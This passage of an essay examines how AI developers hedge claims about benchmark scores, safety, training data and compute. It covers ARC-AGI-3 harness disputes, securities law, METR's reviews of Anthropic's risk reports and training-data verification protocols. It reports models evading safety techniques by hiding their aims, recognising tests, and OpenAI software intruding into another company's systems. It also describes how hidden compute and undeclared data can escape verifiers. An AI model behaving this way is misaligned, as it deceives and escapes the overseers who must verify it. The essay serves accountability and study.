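A table can make a comparison without a sentence stating it, which leaves no obvious place for a qualifier. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found this in claims that a compressed model, a smaller version that is cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. Of six model cards from one publisher, all with the same underlying evidence, three made the claim in prose, two put two scores side by side, and one left it to a table cell.

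ARC Prize did better at first. Its launch-day post, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, put "63% on ARC-AGI-3" first and then "99% via a new provider adapter harness". Anyone copying that line would have copied both scores and the reason for the difference. But the next line said that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of levels and didn't mention that this result also came from the adapter. OpenAI's announcement quotes an ARC Prize representative making the same claim, again without mentioning the adapter.

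ARC Prize promised to report both kinds of result on its leaderboard, "with each evaluation condition clearly labeled". According to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a result may come from either harness. But the *Results* table lists GPT-6.2's 100.00% in a column headed only "ARC-AGI-3", along with the older standard scores of 7.78% and 30.16%.

Journalists differed in how they reported the two scores. Buntz (2026) fitted both into the headline of *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, which went on to describe the adapter score as near-perfect, so lack of space doesn't justify leaving one out. The Next Web (2026) listed the 99.9% among OpenAI's "striking numbers" without naming the harness beside it. Soon afterwards it published *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which set out both scores clearly. That headline overstates the harness's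 role, since much the same settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%. In November, the Brazilian technology site TecStudio (2026) published *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, whose headline gave only the 100% score, along with users' complaints about the model.

### Which score is the right one?

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the higher score. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex let them do so. A test that discards the reasoning after each move measures the models in a setup few customers will use. The Decoder reported a further dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked such features.

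ARC Prize answers that the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The 100% matters more to a business that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's software. Somebody comparing models from different developers needs the 70.3%, or adapter scores for every model.

Harness builders can raise scores substantially. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using its own harness, against the official 30.16%. Strands Agents has an obvious interest in that result and presumably ran the public games, while the official score comes from games that ARC Prize holds back. Even so, a score reported without its harness is incomplete, as DeepSeek's training cost was without a statement of what it excluded.

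Software could catch some of these omissions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that compares reports of the same model on the same test, flags scores that differ by more than 5%, and shows which details of the setup differ. It would flag the two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. But it needs at least two reports, and its fixed threshold does not account for ordinary variation between runs.

### The Llama that nobody could download

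In an older episode, the qualifier concerned the model itself. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which the company had tuned for conversation and had not released.

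Meta accurately labeled the model "experimental" next to the score. Readers still learned very little from the label, because most of them would not have guessed that they were downloading a different model from the one tested. A developer could reproduce OpenAI's harness by turning on two settings, but nobody outside Meta could run the experimental Maverick on their own computers.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please voters. It published more than 2,000 head-to-head votes so people could see what voters had preferred, and changed its policies to require fair and reproducible evaluation. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd.

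Substitutions of this sort still occur but are better labeled. In a footnote to its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that some scores listed under Anthropic's Claude Fable are actually from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards.

### Grading 412 claims

Workado and Meta are single cases that attracted attention because something had gone wrong. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, is broader. It examines 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a standardised testing project at Stanford. Mahule graded each claim on a three-point scale based on principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental body.

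| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The uncertainty range for the overall figure of 38.1% is 33.5% to 42.8%. Mahule calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data and measuring how much the result varies. Treating the 412 claims as independent would give almost exactly the same range. But the claims come from only 92 documents, and a carelessly written model card is likely to contain several weak claims, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The range also doesn't cover disagreement about how to grade a claim.

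One would expect a lower rate for safety, because "designed to avoid harmful output" is much vaguer than "scores 84% on this test", which includes a number that somebody can look up. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered evaluation metrics, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

Calling a claim "unsubstantiated" or "well supported" does not establish whether it is true. Workado could have linked its 98.3% to a real, published test result, and a hurried grader might have given it full marks without noticing that the test used abstracts while the customers wrote advertisements.

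### Opening the box on arrival

A buyer who doubts a bill of lading can open the container when it arrives. Similarly, anyone with access to a model can often test a claim about its capabilities. Claims about training compute and training data are harder to check because training is over by the time the model reaches the public.

A marketer could have checked Workado's claim in an afternoon, at little cost, with 50 texts, half written by colleagues and half by a chatbot. A detector with 98% accuracy should make about one mistake on them, and would make six or more less than one time in a thousand. At 74.5% accuracy, it should make about 13. The free version of the tool might have been enough for this test.

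Other claims cost more to check. ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each of its runs of GPT-6 Astra. Published questions also become less reliable as a test, because a model may have seen them during training, so ARC Prize keeps some of its games private. An outsider can repeat the public part of the test but has to trust ARC Prize for the widely quoted score.

The tester also needs the same model. OpenAI notes that its test environment may give slightly different output from ChatGPT because the instructions and tools differ. The difference is larger for dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products. The launched version refuses to create such attacks. A customer who repeated the test would therefore get a much lower score, which would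 reflect the safeguards more than the model's abilities.

Outsiders can retest an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. A developer can invite an outside tester before release, much as a buyer can send a surveyor to watch a container being packed. ARC Prize must have had early access to GPT-6 Astra, because it published its results on launch day. This testing was useful because it produced a score, 62.7%, that OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

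But the developer chooses whom to invite and which version they see. If it keeps a model for its own use, others won't be able to test it after release and correct a mistaken score. A rule like the FTC's, which requires a company to have evidence before making a claim and to keep contrary results on file, therefore matters more for such a model than it did for Workado's detector, which customers could have tested themselves.

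## Statements of belief and the good-faith defence

Workado stated its 98% as a fact, so the FTC could ask what evidence it had before it published the number. A more cautious company might have written "we believe our detector is highly accurate". Adding "we believe" turns a claim about the product into a claim about what the company thinks of it. The phrase doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds of qualifier, but the closest is attribution, with the company citing itself as the source. American courts have a fairly detailed test for statements of belief, because companies that sell shares to the public use them constantly.

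### A pharmacy company's opinion of its own conduct

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, the largest provider of pharmacy services to American nursing home residents, sold shares under a registration statement, the disclosure document a company files before a public offering. In it, Omnicare twice gave its opinion that its dealings with drug manufacturers and others were lawful. Omnicare also gave some warnings, for example that states had taken action against manufacturers for paying pharmacies that dispensed their products. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued the company.

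The funds relied on section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable if its registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one that readers need in order not to be misled. Investors don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. The appeal court had thought it enough that Omnicare's opinion turned out to be wrong, but the Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back.

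Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, treated the two parts of section 11 separately. Under the first part, a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it later proves wrong. But a company that says "We believe we are obeying the law" makes a false statement about its own belief if it does not believe this.

Under the second part, even a sincere opinion can mislead. According to Vedder Price's *U.S. Supreme Court's Long-Awaited Omnicare Decision*, the Court held that a reasonable investor would assume an opinion was consistent with the information the company had, but would not take it as a guarantee. A company is therefore liable if it omits material facts about its inquiry or knowledge, and those facts conflict with what such an investor would understand from the opinion.

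Lawyers have summarised this rule in two ways that lead to different results. *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers’ liability for misleading statements*, by Robbins Geller, a firm that represents investors, describes an opinion as open to challenge if it "lacked a reasonable basis in fact". Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) locates the fault in what the company omitted, which is closer to what the Court held. On that reading, a company with weak grounds for its opinion can avoid liability by telling readers how weak they are. The Court pointed out that a company could disclose the basis for its opinion or make clear how tentative it was.

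### "We believe our training data was lawfully obtained"

Suppose three AI developers put this sentence in a registration statement. All three believe it, or say they do, but they know different things.

| What the developer knows | Is the sentence untrue? | Does it mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Its lawyers reviewed the sources and licences and found no problem | No, even if a court later finds that some of the data was pirated | Probably not |
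| Nobody has checked, but the managers sincerely assume all is well | No | Probably, because readers expect some legal inquiry behind a legal opinion |
| Its lawyers advised that part of the data was unlawfully obtained | Yes, if the managers accepted the advice; no, if they sincerely disagreed | Very probably, unless the developer discloses the advice |

The second row matters most for AI developers. The law firm White & Case gives the same example from the Court's reasoning, that an investor may take an assertion of legal compliance to rest on some inquiry or legal advice. The developer in the second row could make its sentence honest by adding "but we have not reviewed how our suppliers acquired it". Carriers make similar declarations of ignorance, but few companies would want to include one in a share offering.

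It is less clear how much inquiry is enough for the first row. A developer that read only the licence on SlimPajama would have made an inquiry, but could have learned little from it about the books inside. The Court expected a "meaningful" legal inquiry, which seems to require tracing the data at least as far back as its public documentation goes.

The third row has limits as well. In the Court's example, one junior lawyer at a company doubts that a practice is legal, while six senior colleagues approve it. The company doesn't have to disclose the doubt, since investors know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence. But a written warning from the lawyers who investigated the data would change that, much as it would have mattered if a clerk had seen both of Maersk's weights.

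An investor can't bring a case just by alleging that the opinion was wrong. The complaint must also "call into question the issuer’s basis" for it, as Robbins Geller quote the Court. This is hard for outsiders, who seldom know what a company investigated or what its lawyers told it. The conduct of the developer in the third row is the worst of the three and may be the hardest to detect.

### California's exception

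Section 11 applies only to registration statements. A developer that puts the same sentence on a model card is subject to other laws, and readers of a model card may not expect lawyers to have worked on it. California has gone further on one subject, catastrophic risk, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

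ZwillGen, another law firm, distinguishes two bans. The first applies to large frontier developers, which have the most compute-intensive models and annual revenue above $500 million. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage them, or whether they comply with their own frameworks, the documents they must publish on how they assess and reduce those risks. The second, narrower ban covers smaller frontier developers. Neither ban covers training data or compute as such, so the statement "we believe our training data was lawfully obtained" would normally fall outside both.

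The exception covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A committee analysis for the California Legislature lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Another of those amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

To qualify for the exception, a developer must sincerely believe its statement and have reasonable grounds for it. Suppose a developer publishes "we believe the risk of our model helping to build a biological weapon is low" without having tested the model. Its managers may sincerely believe this, but they would struggle to show reasonable grounds, since a reasonable developer would have run some tests. California's rule treats a failure to investigate much as *Omnicare* does, except that the developer's grounds must be reasonable, and disclosing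 that they are weak is not enough. Disclosure would still help, because adding "we have not tested this" makes the statement less misleading in the first place.

Some of the statements that the ban covers never become public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The amendments made the summaries of those assessments confidential. Outsiders can't test these internal models or read what developers tell the state about them, so they depend on officials to notice false statements.

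### New York's version

New York's original rule was easier on a developer that had not checked its claims, because such a developer could hardly know they were wrong. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required, according to the National Law Review.

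New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as bringing the act closer to California's law, partly by defining large developers by revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. That summary does not include the word "knowingly". Given the amendment's purpose, developers will probably argue that honest and reasonable statements deserve the same protection in New York as in California.

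*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the Californian law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex less than six weeks after the law took effect (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project pointed out that the model had reached the "high risk" threshold and argued that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

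OpenAI replied that this reading of the framework was wrong. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, a model that meets the threshold for high cyber risk needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work for long periods by itself.

The good-faith exception suits part of this dispute well. OpenAI published its interpretation, so a reader of the safety report could see what the company meant by compliance and disagree. OpenAI's position would have been weaker under either half of the exception if it had claimed to comply without disclosing that interpretation.

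But OpenAI wrote the framework. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that drafted it, and there is a good case for doing something similar here. Otherwise a developer could write loose promises, wait to see which model it wants to release, and then "clarify" the promises to permit its release. Nothing in Fortune's account shows that OpenAI did this. The company may have had the narrower meaning in mind all along, and an internal document dated before the release would be good evidence of that.

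The allegation remains unproven, and no enforcement action appears to have followed. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that a later incident, in which OpenAI's software intruded into another company's systems, had also escaped California's AI law. Nobody yet knows how a court would interpret "reasonable under the circumstances".

### METR agrees, with reservations

A developer can show that its belief is reasonable by letting an outsider examine the grounds for it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's grounds several times in 2026.

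The document that METR examined, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers the risk of misalignment, meaning models that do not behave as intended. Anthropic hedges nearly every claim in it with a degree of likelihood. It rates unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, none rated stronger than "unlikely". This reasoning can be sound, because several weak pieces of evidence can together give strong support if they are independent, but they give much less if the same problem could undermine all four. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes one possible problem of this kind, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

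Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as their best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low. Unlike Anthropic, they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

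Somebody who reads only "METR agrees that the risk is low" won't know how soon that agreement could stop applying. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do much harm, the next model may not be safe. Readers could have inferred more about Anthropic's later models if the safeguards had been what persuaded METR.

The doubt about detection also limits how much a verdict of "low" can reassure a reader. In an invented example, a reader starts with a 20% suspicion that a model's risk is higher than "low", and the assessment correctly clears 95% of low-risk models. If it also catches 95% of higher-risk models, a verdict of "low" cuts the reader's suspicion to about 1%. If it catches only half of them, the same verdict cuts the suspicion only to about 12%.

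METR's account of its access helps readers judge its review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could test whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but could check few of the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

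When a company can veto a review of its work, criticism in that review deserves more weight than praise. The company has little reason to block a favourable review, so readers would expect praise whether or not it was deserved. Anthropic let METR's criticism, "far from adequate", be published, and METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The chief worry is that reviewers may soften their criticism in advance to avoid a veto, and readers could not detect this.

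A second review, published in November, covered AI systems that automate research. METR had much more access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. For the redacted part, they have only METR's word, as the buyer of the tuna had only the shipper's word for the 206 loins, though METR is a far better source than a seller describing its own goods.

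In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again qualified its agreement. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its review of the previous report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low". Readers can infer from these reviews that METR does not think Anthropic's conclusions about the July models are wrong, but not that Anthropic has proved them.

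### What Anthropic tells investors

Six days after METR's October review, Anthropic filed for its own public offering. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) warns investors that the information is not complete and may change. It also states that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Investors can still use section 11 to hold Anthropic to the contents once the registration takes effect.

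Anthropic's disclosure on training data combines a statement about the law with a statement of belief. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how certain copyright doctrines apply to training AI models. According to the blog's summary, the company then states a good-faith belief in fair use and warns of copyright liability.

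This wording is much better than a bare "we believe", because investors can see from it that the question is open, which is part of the basis for the belief. The word "authoritatively" matters, since lower courts may already have ruled either way. A belief about fair use also doesn't describe the data, so an investor can't learn from it how many pirated books, if any, Anthropic used. Anthropic's Californian summary, which used the phrase "may include", was vague on the same subject.

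Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Investors may reasonably care more about what the company will owe than about how much computation it used. But the figure doesn't show how many operations went into any model, so it can't be used to check a declaration under the EU's compute threshold.

AI developers typically hedge claims about the dangers of AI with "could" and "may". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warns in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public, while Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. Both have a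 point. Ordinary companies do not warn of human extinction, but the word "could" does not commit Anthropic to any claim about how likely extinction is.

In the most informative of these sentences, Anthropic states as a fact that its models now get around some safety techniques more easily, in part by hiding their aims, and adds that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". METR had just expressed doubt that Anthropic's present methods would detect a higher risk, so an investor could fairly ask whether the weakness already exists or is only a future possibility. If Anthropic's own researchers shared METR's doubt, "may decline" would begin to look like the printed clause about rust, which was true of steel in general when the carrier knew about the steel on its ship. But nothing public shows that they did, and Anthropic discloses much of the problem in the first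 half of the sentence.

The stakes also differ greatly between the two kinds of document. Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* reports that the company planned to raise around $61 billion. If a misleading sentence in the registration statement cost buyers 1% of that, they would lose $610 million. The same sentence in a safety report would risk a Californian penalty of at most $1 million per violation. A company's lawyers will therefore tend to add warnings to the registration statement, where omitting a risk is expensive. In the safety report, commercial pressure favours reassurance, and the law only weakly discourages it.

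### Does good faith reward not looking?

The case for the exception is that nobody can measure catastrophic risk precisely, so an honest developer that publishes 186 pages of estimates, as Anthropic did, will get some of them wrong. If each mistake could bring a penalty, the safest course would be to publish as little as the law allows and to use vague wording such as "our models may pose risks", which can't be false. The exception lets a developer write "we think this risk is low, for these reasons", and an organization like METR can then challenge the reasons.

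Justice Scalia had a related worry in *Omnicare*, where he agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. He thought an objective standard would invite lawsuits over sincere opinions, since a plaintiff can always claim that a company's investigation was inadequate, even if the company thought it was thorough enough. He would instead have asked whether the speaker honestly considered the basis for the opinion adequate.

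The opposing argument is that a company can easily be honest if it has avoided finding out the truth. Suppose two developers both state that they believe their models can't help with cyberattacks. One spent $2 million on tests and found a worrying result that it judged unimportant. The other ran no tests. A regulator that investigates will find a damaging memo at the first company and nothing at the second, so a pure sincerity test would put the first at greater legal risk.

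California's second condition, that a statement be "reasonable under the circumstances", is meant to prevent this, and Scalia's standard would make it much weaker. The condition lets the Attorney General ask why the second developer ran no tests. Its weakness, which also helped Maersk, is that a defendant can point to what the rest of the industry was doing at the time. Only a handful of companies build the largest models, so a low standard shared among them could pass as reasonable.

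The evidence of what developers ought to check is better than the evidence Stournaras had about carriers in 2019. Large developers must publish frameworks that describe their own tests, and a developer that skips a test it promised can hardly call its confidence reasonable. Published criticism is also evidence. If Anthropic repeated its "low" rating using the same methods after METR's October review, it could not claim that nobody had questioned them.

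Evidence of what a developer privately knew is harder to get, and California weakened its own rule here. The people most likely to know that nobody ran the tests are those who worked on the model, but the amendments that added the good-faith exception also removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections.

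## Proof of training data

If outsiders could check how a developer trained its model, they would have less need to know what its managers believed about it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by researchers from universities, companies and policy groups, listed ways for developers to make claims that others could verify, including third-party audits and a detailed measurement of the computing used in a single project. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier, such as an auditor or regulator, that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset.

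### How the protocol works

1. The developer hashes every item in its dataset, adds a random number of its own, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed fixes the model's starting values and the order in which it will see the data.
2. It trains the model and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Developers of large models usually do this anyway.
3. It gives the verifier the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
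4. The verifier recomputes the seed, confirms that the starting values and final weights match the record, and runs cheap tests on every segment of training between two checkpoints.
5. The verifier retrains any suspicious segments, plus a few chosen at random, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. Chips introduce small random differences, so the weights only have to be close.

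The seed is meant to stop a developer from inventing a history for a model it already has. Otherwise, the developer could choose "random" starting values close to the finished weights and declare a short, innocent run. Because changing one character of the dataset produces a completely different order, the developer cannot easily work backwards from the model it wants. Choi and colleagues support this with an informal argument rather than a proof.

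The cheap tests use the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, the protocol measures memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. If the loss on held-out text stays at 3.2 while the loss on a passage falls from 3.2 to 3.1, M rises from 0 to 0.1. M should jump in this way, on average, for the passages that the developer says it used in a segment. If the developer skipped them, there is no such jump.

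These tests take as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. For each segment, the verifier calculates losses on four samples, each equal to 1% of the segment's data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text (4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%). The main experiment had 18 segments, so each one the verifier retrained would have added another 5.6%. More frequent checkpoints would make the segments shorter, so retraining each one would take less compute.

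### What it caught and what it missed

Choi and colleagues tested false records mainly on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They found the same memorisation effect in published checkpoints of open Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, calculated with the formula used earlier for DeepSeek-V3. This is roughly 1.5 million times less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

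| False record | How the verifier could detect it |
|---|---|
| The developer joins the start of one run to the end of another, hiding the second run's early data | The weights jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the data before it |
| It invents checkpoints to smooth over that jump | The invented checkpoints show no memorisation of the data they supposedly learned from |
| It claims to have used data that it skipped | The memorisation tests show it, even when only 5% of a segment is missing |
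| It uses data that it does not declare | The memorisation tests miss it, but retraining produces different weights |

Undeclared data is the hardest to detect because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. In the experiments, adding 50% more ordinary text, or 5% computer code, to one segment changed the weights by an unusual amount, so the verifier knew where to retrain. But a developer that added a modest amount to only a few segments would probably avoid detection.

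For the authors suing Adobe, this would make the protocol useful against only some lies. Books made up 4.2% of SlimPajama. If a developer trained on all of it and left the books off its record, retraining almost any segment should reveal a mismatch. A single book of average length accounts for only about one token in 4.7 million, so the protocol would almost certainly miss its omission. Choi and colleagues say the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. It can also miss small direct edits to the weights.

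The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts at a task, so the developer has no finished dataset to hash at the start. The gap was modest in 2023, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason and act as agents.

### Before and after 2023

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of retraining selected segments. The owner of a stolen model could use it to show that it had done the training, and a company that paid outsiders to train a model could use it to check that they had done the work. In both cases a cheat wants to save effort, so a forged record is a problem only if it takes less effort than honest training. Jia and colleagues argued that forgery would take at least as much. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers disproved this by constructing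 logs that pass the check and take less effort to produce than honest training.

The 2023 protocol blocks the published attacks that its designers thought practical at scale. Stopping a developer that wants to hide pirated books is harder, because such a developer may be willing to spend more than an honest one would.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the best recent successor. The system keeps a signed record of every update to the model during training, including a fingerprint of the data and of the weights before and after. It then replays a random sample of updates, 1% in the main tests, to check that the declared data produces the declared change. At that rate, if each replay reliably exposes a bad update, a developer has a 99% chance of slipping in one undetected but less than a 1% chance of slipping in 500. Liu and Sharma found that their system detected added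 data much more reliably than the 2023 memorisation tests did.

The system's designers tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and training the largest took at most 19% longer than usual. If that overhead held for DeepSeek-V3, it would add about $1.1 million to the $5.6 million cost of the run. The system's weak point is the program that signs the record. In the fast version, this program runs on the developer's own machine, and the designers assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour. They also describe a slower, cryptographic alternative that would not need this assumption.

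Other researchers use zero-knowledge proofs, which let somebody prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Proving a whole training run this way takes far too long. One system needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a fairly small image network. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months to prove, and each step would probably take longer for a language model.

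*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves the finished model's test score instead. The developer first commits to the model's weights by publishing a value that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score those weights achieve. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations that the prototype covers took 131 seconds. The proof does not cover training data, but it would suit capability claims. With such a proof, Meta could not have tested one Llama and released another unnoticed, because its commitment would not have matched the downloaded file.

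### What a signature proves

Signing a record is much cheaper than proving it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that developers sign six kinds of information about a training run:

- the datasets, with their versions and hashes, and how the developer sampled from them;
- the training code;
- the software environment;
- the main settings, such as the learning rate;
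- the type of chip and its drivers;
- the start and end times, with hashes of the logs and of the finished model.

The last hash ties the record to the released file. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute its hash, and if even one byte of the file differs, the record does not apply to that copy. Tan and colleagues would sign with Sigstore, a free signing service. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that Sigstore links a short-lived key to an identity the signer already has and enters each signature in a log others can inspect.

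As with a C2PA record, the signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was true when made. Alembery could have put a valid signature on a declaration of 350,880 kg of copper scrap. A developer could likewise sign the hash of a fully licensed dataset and then train on a different one. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current approaches lack an efficient way to bind attestations about training data to the resulting model.

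Signatures are still useful because they stop people from later changing their account of the data. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests entering the hashes of datasets in a permanent public log before training starts. A developer that did this could not substitute a cleaner list after somebody sued it. In *Sentry* (2025), each supplier signs its own dataset, and the system checks the signature when the developer uses the data. If Cerebras had signed SlimPajama in this way, Adobe could prove exactly what it had received and from whom, but not whether the books were licensed.

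Tan and colleagues also want a missing record to have consequences. They propose a gate that would allow, quarantine or block a model before a company uses it, and would quarantine any model that arrived with too little evidence. A bare NOASSERTION in a software inventory has no such effect. Their position paper includes a plan for experiments but no results yet. Signing, the part already in wide use, is simpler. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to a source listed in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). A customer can be confident that a signed file came from NVIDIA, but the signature doesn't show what went into the model.

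### Can a power meter weigh a training run?

For compute, a power meter is the nearest physical equivalent to a port's scales. Every operation uses energy, and a verifier can attach a meter to the supply cable without trusting the developer's chips or software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work such a meter could miss.

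But the energy an operation uses varies, unlike the weight of a tonne of copper. Among the operations measured on Nvidia's A100 chips, the most energy-intensive used about 25 times as much energy as the least. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also mattered.

Even a verifier that can confirm the declared format has a wide gap to deal with. Work in a common 16-bit format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. A cheat can do its declared work at the low price, while the verifier has to allow for the high one. That leaves 1.09 picojoules for every declared operation to spend on hidden 8-bit operations, which can cost as little as 0.51 each. As a formula,

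hidden operations ≤ (1.09 × declared operations + spare idle energy) ÷ 0.51

with the energy in picojoules. If declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity, the first term allows hidden work equal to about 90% of capacity, and uncertainty about idle power allows another 26%. The total is 116%. This also just fits into the unused 58% of the time, because the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast.

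The 116% is a worst case, and its assumptions may not all hold in a single run. The hidden operations that used the least energy multiplied zeros, which would not train anything. But Kimpson and colleagues built an actual schedule that hid 41% of a machine's capacity while drawing no more energy than an honest run. They could lower the theoretical limit to 5.9% only by giving the verifier several more advantages, including a reading of the chip's clock speed that no verifier can currently get.

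Power measurements are better at showing what sort of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training from other work on a single H200 chip with 97% accuracy. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) first recorded a chip doing permitted work and then looked for anything different. This method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

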